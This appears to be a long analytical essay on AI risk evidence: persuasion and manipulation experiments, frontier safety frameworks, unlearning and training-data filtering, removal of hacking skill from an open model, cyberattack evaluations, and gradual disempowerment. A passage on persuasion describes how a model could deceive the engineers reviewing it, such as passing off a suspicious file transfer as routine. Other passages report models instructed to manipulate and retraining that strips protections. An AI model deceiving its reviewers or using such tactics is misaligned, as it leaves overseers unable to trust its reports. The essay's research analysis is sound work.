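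The evidence for causal separability is stronger. Picking the best of 12 replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, raised its effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. Picking among replies doesn't change the model that writes them, so its programming and mathematics did not improve. The two training methods also separated persuasiveness from accuracy, since imitation improved only accuracy, while selection improved persuasiveness but somewhat reduced accuracy.

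Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. Their experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. Few people have such data. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, restricts the sharing of transcripts from a later study, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

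The experiments also show that developers can make a model more persuasive without improving its general ability, but they did not test whether developers can build an excellent explainer that is bad at persuading. That would probably be much harder, because the models persuaded best by supplying a lot of relevant information, which people also want from a tutor.

### Better than champion debaters, at typing speed

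The later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people, including debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers were professional fundraisers. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

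| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the human persuaders in these debates did as well as the average AI.

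Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Customers also like fast, detailed answers, so this part of the danger comes directly from ordinary product improvements. The advantage may be smaller in speech, where a model can't deliver 300 words in a second.

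The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite other experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to give them up. A developer therefore can't rely on users to notice when a persuasive model makes false claims.

The researchers also tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

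When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the humans' effect on opinion, and they found no detectable effect on a new donation.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues set out to measure manipulation, which neither of those studies had tried to do. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictional investment funds or chose between two fictional food supplements. One group then read a set of one-sided cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For some of these participants, the researchers told the model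 to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the rest, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the investment task, 327 people (65%) switched to the other fund after talking with the manipulative model and 175 didn't, so the odds were 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 (35%) switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87/0.54, or about 3.4.

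| Outcome, compared with reading cards | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, model told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides, model given only a goal | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Committed some of their bonus, model told to manipulate | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
| Committed some of their bonus, model given only a goal | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

(An asterisk means that the 95% interval includes 1, so the difference could be chance.)

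The large numbers for investment come from comparing a conversation with a set of cards, so they don't measure the effect of manipulation alone. The 2025 study had already found that conversation is more persuasive than a written message even when nobody asks the model to manipulate. It is better to compare the two versions of Gemini. Across three subjects and four outcomes, the manipulative version did significantly better in only three of the 12 comparisons, all of them about beliefs rather than what people did afterwards. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the other version also hid its goal, which rational persuasion doesn't do.

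In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet it was nearly as successful at changing minds in one case as in the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about other sources were correlated with more. This does not show that the techniques caused the difference, since the model may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, counting manipulative phrases tells a developer about the model's propensity to manipulate and rather little about its ability to change minds.

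The results also varied by subject and country. Gemini was least effective on health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because of its safety training. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. Testing manipulation on one subject in one country could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of its effect on other subjects or in other countries.

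### From a change of opinion to extreme harm

None of these experiments involves anything close to extreme harm, partly because it would be unethical to, for example, persuade people to give up their real savings. Whether the results matter for catastrophe depends on what an attacker or a misaligned model would need people to do.

The main obstacle to mass influence is reach. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into a 14-minute conversation with an AI, the typical length in the 2026 study, and moves each by 12.9 points. Average opinion across all voters then moves by about a quarter of a point. After some months, when the shift per person is down to 1.9 points, the average shift is 0.04 points. The initial shift might decide a very close vote, but that is far less severe than thousands of deaths, and the other side can use the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both studies that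 few people may choose to have political conversations this long outside a paid survey.

The calculation changes if the persuader is a chatbot that people already use every day, because nobody has to recruit the hundreds of millions who talk to one each week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls such a system could decide which positions it argues for. Their follow-up measured the effect of separate conversations. They don't know whether the effects of daily ones would add up or fade just as fast, which is the most important missing measurement for this threat.

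A model's success in recruiting helpers depends more on a few unusual people than on the average response. Suppose a model asks strangers to do something plainly illegal, and that one in 1,000 agrees while one in 100 reports the request to the police. The model then has only about a 9% chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. A model that first persuaded people to do small, harmless favours might have a much better chance. The donation experiment is the closest evidence, because it measured action, but giving a few pence to a well-known charity requires almost no trust.

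Deceiving an overseer could take only one conversation. A model might convince the engineer reviewing its work that a suspicious transfer of files was routine. We can infer little about this risk from a small average effect, because the overseer is trained, knows they are dealing with an AI and can check its claims, whereas participants in Google DeepMind's study couldn't leave their browser window to look anything up. In the 2026 debates, 48% of those who at first opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. If a model had to convince three reviewers independently, each with a 48% chance of being persuaded, it would succeed 11% of the time, and real reviewers should be harder to convince. But reviewers under time pressure may rely on the model's own explanation, and a model that can write 37 plausible claims in a few minutes can easily produce them faster than reviewers can check them.

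### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the April 2025 version, saying it did "not fit the criteria for inclusion", meaning the five criteria for severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse.

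The experiments support part of this reasoning. Effects on opinion that mostly fade within a year don't look irremediable, and the causal pathway from a changed opinion to thousands of deaths is long. But researchers have now measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people, which undercuts any argument that it can't be measured. The experiments also show that models can be more persuasive than experts, so the case for calling the threat new is stronger than it was in 2025.

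Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered its inclusion a strength of the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and he objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a research category. His objection is strongest for the risk to overseers, because a ban on political manipulation restricts OpenAI's customers but does not measure whether a model could persuade its own reviewers.

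Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Adler's criticism was general, but it matters especially for persuasion, because the 2025 experiments found that extra training and instructions could increase a model's persuasiveness more than a large increase in its size could.

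Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation. At this level, a model may pose a greater risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company's definition, reported in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The company presented the change as a way to stay ahead of emerging risks. Google DeepMind (2026) added that AI is becoming part of everyday life, so developers need to know that people can't misuse it in this way.

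"Substantially" in the definition could mean an odds ratio of 1.5 or of 15, and the experiments with Gemini don't establish which result would meet the threshold. A supporter of OpenAI's decision could fairly ask what the threshold commits Google DeepMind to. The company could reply that setting a threshold early obliged it to build the tests. That is roughly what happened, since a spokesperson told Axios in September 2025 that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants.

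By late 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were closer in their positions on manipulation than they appear from their lists. Google DeepMind kept manipulation in the April 2026 version of its framework, version 3.1, but called the threshold "exploratory". OpenAI used the same word for the manipulation entry in its document for European and Californian law, but its own framework still left out persuasion in November.

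Neither Google DeepMind's nor OpenAI's manipulation category clearly covers a model that manipulates the people supervising it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse by people, while its separate section on misalignment covers stealth and situational awareness. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation gives influence operations and election interference as examples, and its loss-of-control levels focus on hiding from monitors. Researchers could test for this directly by asking a model to get flawed work approved by experienced reviewers who have their usual tools and know it may be lying, then counting how often the reviewers approve the work.

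## Removing dangerous knowledge and hacking skill from useful models

The most direct way to test whether a model's usefulness depends on a dangerous ability is to remove the ability and measure how much usefulness is lost. In 2025, researchers kept facts about biological threats out of a model's training and found no loss in unrelated subjects. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar approach to try to remove hacking skill. Its model could still exploit 81% of the software flaws in the company's test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with nothing removed.

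These results suggest that developers can remove specialised facts from a model with little loss of ordinary usefulness, but can't do the same with a general skill that someone applies to a harmful end. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in ways that have little to do with facts and skills.

### Unlearning changes a finished model

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses a particular body of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a way to reduce malicious use. The paper also presented the weapons-knowledge questions whose scores closely tracked general ability, and shared a collection of biology documents for models to unlearn.

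A method called circuit breaking shows how unlearning can work:

1. Researchers collect documents that teach the unwanted subject, and a second set of ordinary documents.
2. They run both sets through the model and record the activity inside its network.
3. They train small add-ons at several layers of the network. For the unwanted documents, the training pushes the activity until it is perpendicular to what it was before, which should scramble the information. For the ordinary documents, it keeps the activity as it was.
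4. They test the model on the unwanted subject and on everything else.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model is much cheaper than training a new one, and at first it seems to work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking suppressed hazardous biology knowledge well, with only minor effects on general abilities.

But the knowledge often comes back. Outsiders who can download a model can also retrain it, and O'Brien and colleagues report that retraining can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps. (In each step, the model processes a batch of text and its connections change slightly.) Even retraining on harmless text can undo a protection. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained their models on Wikipedia text, so a company that adapted a model protected this way to its own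 documents might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

One explanation, from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, is that late training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. If so, unlearning of this kind is a poor test of whether hazardous knowledge can be separated from general ability, because the model keeps both.

### Filtering keeps the material out of training

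Filtering avoids this problem because the model is never trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched all the training text and kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the documents searched.

In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checked whether the flagged documents dealt with the hazardous topics. This was necessary because a news report about flu vaccines, for example, might mention viruses and pathogens without containing anything dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

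The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. This was a blunt method, since the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the last phase of training, where the researchers tried the filter with and without it.

The researchers also had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with about 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, without showing the options together. On this harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

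The researchers found no overall loss on the general tests, which covered common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to know hazardous biology to be good at law or physics, but weaker evidence that filtering preserves its knowledge of harmless biology. A filter that discards so many acceptable documents could make a model less useful to someone developing vaccines, and a general benchmark would barely show the difference.

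The filtered models also withstood retraining much better than the unlearned ones. They remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much retraining as the other protections withstood. This attack took only about 17 hours on two chips and about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and a government could do far more. With enough of the filtered-out material, a model could presumably learn everything it had missed.

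O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology instead of accurate biology. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all mentioned filtering their training data when O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, but they found that no developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from small models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in this experiment. A model of that size that knows ordinary chemistry and biology well might work out some of the facts removed from its training data.

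### A filtered model can still read

Filtering removes knowledge stored in a model, but the model can still understand a text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question.

Circuit breaking helped more here because it also disrupted the model's processing of the abstract. Combining it with filtering worked best against most attacks, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

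O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model would help little. This is convincing for a trained biologist, but a beginner may not understand the paper, and explaining difficult papers is one of the things people most want from a chatbot. Filtering therefore protects best when the material is hard to find, and less when it is easy to find but hard to understand.

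A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use this limit to its advantage. It could leave dual-use facts out of the model, store them in a separate database, and connect the database for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, but not for anonymous users.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot couldn't use that arrangement, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that anyone can download. The company can't monitor what people do with their copies or take the copies back, so it tried to reduce the model's hacking skill before release.

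K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in text used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release but kept the general coding tasks.

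The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program's source code, a short hint, and three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models on the same test. The last column of the table is a calculation, not something Moonshot published.

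| Model | Flaws exploited | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks. If that is its real size, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed. Two equally skilled models would differ by that much, in that direction, about a third of the time, so the removal may have had no effect. With only 21 tasks, the true effect could also be much larger than 9.5 points. Even after the removal, the model solved ten more tasks than K3, a difference much too large to attribute to chance.

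Scores near 100% can also understate a loss of skill. The share of flaws that the model failed to exploit doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If the three attempts at each task were independent, the success rate per attempt fell from about 54% to 43%. Someone with only one chance would notice this drop, but it would matter little to an attacker who could keep trying.

Removing the security data seems to have had little effect on the score, though. The full training raised it by 57 points, and the removal undid only a sixth of that. This doesn't fit well with Moonshot's explanation for the rise. If the security data had been the main cause, the released model should have scored much closer to K3.

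### Why so little hacking skill was lost

The most likely reason is that general coding practice teaches most of the same skill. An engineer fixing a program that crashes has to work out what it does with input its author didn't expect, and an attacker needs the same understanding. Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks also trains a model to use tools, notice that an approach has failed and try another, all of which help an intruder.

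Two other explanations are compatible with the first. One is that Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, so K3 presumably kept whatever it had learned about security in its initial training. This was a weaker intervention than the biology filter, which covered training from the beginning. The other is that the test gave the model the source code and a hint. Similarly, the filtered models did well on the biology test when they were given the abstracts.

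The released model, K3.1 Pro, is clearly still useful for ordinary work. It scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On a Moonshot test built to provoke factual errors, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3%. But measuring how the removal affected usefulness would require comparing the model's coding score with that of the version that kept the security data.

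The results are more informative about the opposite question, whether a developer can teach a model to code better without also teaching it to hack. After Moonshot removed the security material it had identified, further training still raised the exploit score from 33% to 81%. Maier concludes that offensive capability emerges from general training data. This seems broadly right, although a search for security material in a huge training set is bound to miss some of it.

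Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want open-weight models to push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also argues that defenders can use open models to check old code that people rarely review for security. But the lead of closed models is limited reassurance, because their developers can refuse requests and suspend accounts, and a criminal may prefer a weaker model that can be downloaded and used without those obstacles.

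### Hacking ability at the largest American companies

Moonshot's finding fits what government testers had already suspected. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming rather than the result of explicit training.

Models have improved very fast since then. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reports that the model finished in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

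By September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

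Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

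*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder network than the one Mythos Preview finished in April. The harder network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

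Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, so this is dependable skill rather than luck. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target.

These tests show how strong the hacking skill has become, but they can't identify its cause. Astra may be a better hacker than Sol because it is a better programmer or because OpenAI trained it on more security tasks. Moonshot's comparison is better evidence that the skill comes from general coding ability, even though its model is weaker and its test is small.

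### Guarding a skill instead of removing it

OpenAI's published precautions for Astra leave the hacking skill in the model and control its use. The company trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In tests designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems look for misuse across conversations and can stop suspicious activity. At launch, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced security work to a small group of testers and later open it to more people who defend computer systems.

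This keeps the skill useful to defenders, who need a model that can find serious flaws before criminals do. But OpenAI warns that the checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't seem directly related to security. For example, an agent that has been running for hours on a harmless program may stop to wait for a review.

A company that fails to separate hacking from programming inside the model can still separate them imperfectly in the product. Customers face interruptions, but the model keeps its abilities. An open-weight developer doesn't have this option, so whether removal works matters much more to Moonshot than to OpenAI.

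### Facts, skills and the experiment nobody has published

As the table shows, the biology filter and Moonshot's removal differed in many ways besides whether they targeted facts or skills. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that facts can be separated from a model's ordinary usefulness while skills can't.

| | Biology filter | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What developers removed | Documents on hazardous biology | Security documents and security tasks |
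| When | From the start of training | In the later stages |
| Size of model | 6.9 billion parameters | Nearly 3 trillion |
| What the main test required | Recalling facts | Attacking a program, with its source code and a hint |
| Harmful score afterwards | Chance level on the harder test | 81%, down from 90.5% |
| Effect on other abilities | No overall loss found outside biology | Still close to the best coding models |

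The kind of test may matter most. When the biology researchers supplied the relevant text, their filtered models also did well at hazardous biology. This suggests distinguishing what a model has to remember from what it can work out from the material it is given. Biology and hacking each involve both. For example, knowing which mutations researchers have observed in a virus requires memory, while working out why an experiment failed is closer to debugging. A filter that removes the facts might therefore leave much of the troubleshooting ability intact.

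On this view, hacking skill is hard to remove from a model partly because the attacker usually has the programs to study, and a model can run them and see what happens. Dangerous biological knowledge is easier to keep from a model because some of the key information is in a few specialised papers, and a model can't test its guesses without a laboratory.

Some evidence already counts against the idea that good coding ability automatically brings hacking skill. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in an independent British test of hacking. The US standards agency NIST gave K3 32% on ExploitBench.

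K3 was also behind in mathematics, so the benchmarks may have overstated its general ability. One proposed reason is that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. That training might have copied the abilities that show up in ordinary use but missed the deeper ones. An American official has accused Moonshot of training on those outputs, and The Decoder notes that the hacking results lend the accusation some support but don't prove it.

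K3.1 Pro is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, yet Moonshot ranks it behind closed models in hacking. So, at least across companies, the best score on a coding test doesn't guarantee the greatest skill at breaking into systems. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that one benchmark is a poor measure of programming ability, and that the models also differ in how much security training they received. But the second point would be a large concession, because it implies that developers have some control over how well their models hack.

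A better test would combine the strengths of both experiments. A developer would train two large models from scratch, one of them without security material at any stage, and publish the coding and exploit scores of each. If the filtered model programmed equally well but could exploit only a small share of the flaws, the claim that developers can't remove general skills without making a model less useful would be wrong, at least for hacking. If its exploit score barely fell, the claim would be much stronger than it is now. If both scores fell, the security material had probably helped teach the model general programming.

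The half of the hypothesis about facts could also be wrong. It would be in doubt if a very large model trained without hazardous biology still answered the questions well above chance by reasoning from ordinary science, or if the filter made the model noticeably worse at medicine.

Either experiment would also need the retraining test that the small biology models went through. Other people could write security tasks like those Moonshot left out and train the model on them. If a modest amount of this training returned the exploit score to 90%, the removal would stop only attackers who lacked the hardware to retrain a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters.

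## The argument that ordinary usefulness is itself a route to catastrophe

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI that does ordinary jobs well could cause humanity to lose control of its future permanently. This could happen even if developers removed every ability on the lists of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design and manipulation, because companies and governments that no longer need people might stop serving them.

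This is one of the structural risks that Shevlane and colleagues left off their 2023 list.

### Why institutions serve people now

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because they have a job too. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Because people do most of the work and most of the buying, the economy produces much of what they want without anyone planning it.

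People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society whose institutions didn't need people.

| | Why it needs people now | What dependable AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers make the goods and spend their wages | Firms use AI instead, and less money reaches households |
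| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out | AI systems write, recommend and pass on ideas, including harmful ones |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders | AI businesses pay the taxes, and AI does the administration and policing |

This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A firm that has a person approve every purchase loses business to a faster rival, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind one that automates their work.

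People could lose influence while getting richer. In an invented example, the economy grows 20-fold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 10%. They can buy twice as much as before, but they now compete for land and energy with only a tenth of total spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI businesses push up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

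### Whether AI will replace people or work for them

The argument requires AI to replace people in nearly every role, so it depends heavily on how reliable AI agents are. A company can't leave payroll to an agent as inconsistent as many of those in the Princeton study. Making agents more reliable would prevent accidents, but it would also let companies do without their last human supervisors.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) points out that factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs. It also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary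 Government Intervention?*, cites newer evidence from the journalist Derek Thompson that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The employment data can't show whether that claim is right. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so healthy wages today are consistent with either slow or fast spread.

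Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. This should hold as long as human supervisors improve the results. If supervisors eventually only slow the work down, the same competition that led companies to create these jobs will lead companies to cut them.

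### Who would lose power, and to whom

The best evidence that governments need a reason to serve their people comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil money. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, so their citizens have less influence. Their governments can also buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A country that got most of its tax revenue from AI businesses might come to resemble a rentier state.

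Norway is one exception, having earned large oil revenues for decades and remained a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and offices. Norway therefore shows that a government can depend less on its people in one respect without disaster, but not that it can safely stop needing them altogether.

Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them well because they vote and own property, which makes them a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues. Laws might protect everyone in the same way. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues, however, that property and contract rights keep trade going only while an AI system gains more from trading than from breaking the agreement. If the law binds the system anyway, people's safety depends on whoever enforces the law.

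In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that they would all lose power. People would own the AI systems, so if the systems earned no wages, all the income would go to those owners. If the systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expects wealth to end up with a small number of people rather than with AI systems.

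Ownership may not be enough to keep power, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Taxing AI to support households would prevent poverty, but it would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

For someone who owns no shares, it makes little difference whether decisions pass to AI or to a few hundred owners. But the distinction affects whether the outcome counts as human disempowerment, because the owners would still be people who could change course.

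Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and countries would lose power themselves. If truthful AI advisers warned them of what was coming, they would have strong reason to make a deal. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

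In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argued that loyal AI advisers might not be enough, because two sides in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree. Perhaps each diplomat would find cleverer ways to commit its side to a threat. The co-author was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

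People might also fight back long before they were powerless. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and leaves out conflict and organised opposition. Opposition makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it might not succeed. Businesses that profit from AI could lobby as tobacco companies did, and an automated police force might break up protests before they grew. Davidson rightly argues that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond, but they would have to act while they still had influence.

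Researchers might already be able to measure an early stage of this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still do some of it.

The catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a model to hack, lie or escape. But a model able to replace nearly everyone could also replace AI researchers, which would put it well above OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, so evaluators would probably find dangerous capabilities in it. The company would then add safeguards such as better security and more refusals, but these would not stop an insurer from replacing its staff with AI.

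### Customers pay for the next model

Usefulness also contributes to danger by bringing in revenue. A company sells a useful model and spends the income on chips and researchers to train a stronger one. Among the chat models of 2024, those trained with more computing power tended to have more knowledge of dangerous biology, so revenue from people who use a model for spreadsheets could fund a later model with hazardous knowledge they never wanted.

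Anthropic's finances show how large these sums have become. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is required for a stock market listing. The figures below come from the research firm Sacra and from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure costs, first nine months of 2025 | $4.4 billion |
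| The same costs, first nine months of 2026 | $18.8 billion |
| Cash flow from operations, first nine months of 2026 | +$6.6 billion |
| Money raised from investors | $141 billion |
| Money on hand | $131 billion |
| Commitments to pay for computing | About $800 billion |

Positive cash flow from operations means that the business took in more money than it spent on running itself, even after costs had more than quadrupled. This measure excludes purchases of long-lived equipment. Anthropic also still has nearly all the money it raised. Customers therefore seem to have paid for most of its computing so far.

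Sacra puts third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times computing costs, or about $17 billion. But at that rate, the $800 billion in commitments equals nearly 12 years' revenue, so Anthropic is counting on far higher sales or much more investment. Usefulness matters either way, since investors are largely betting on what customers will buy.

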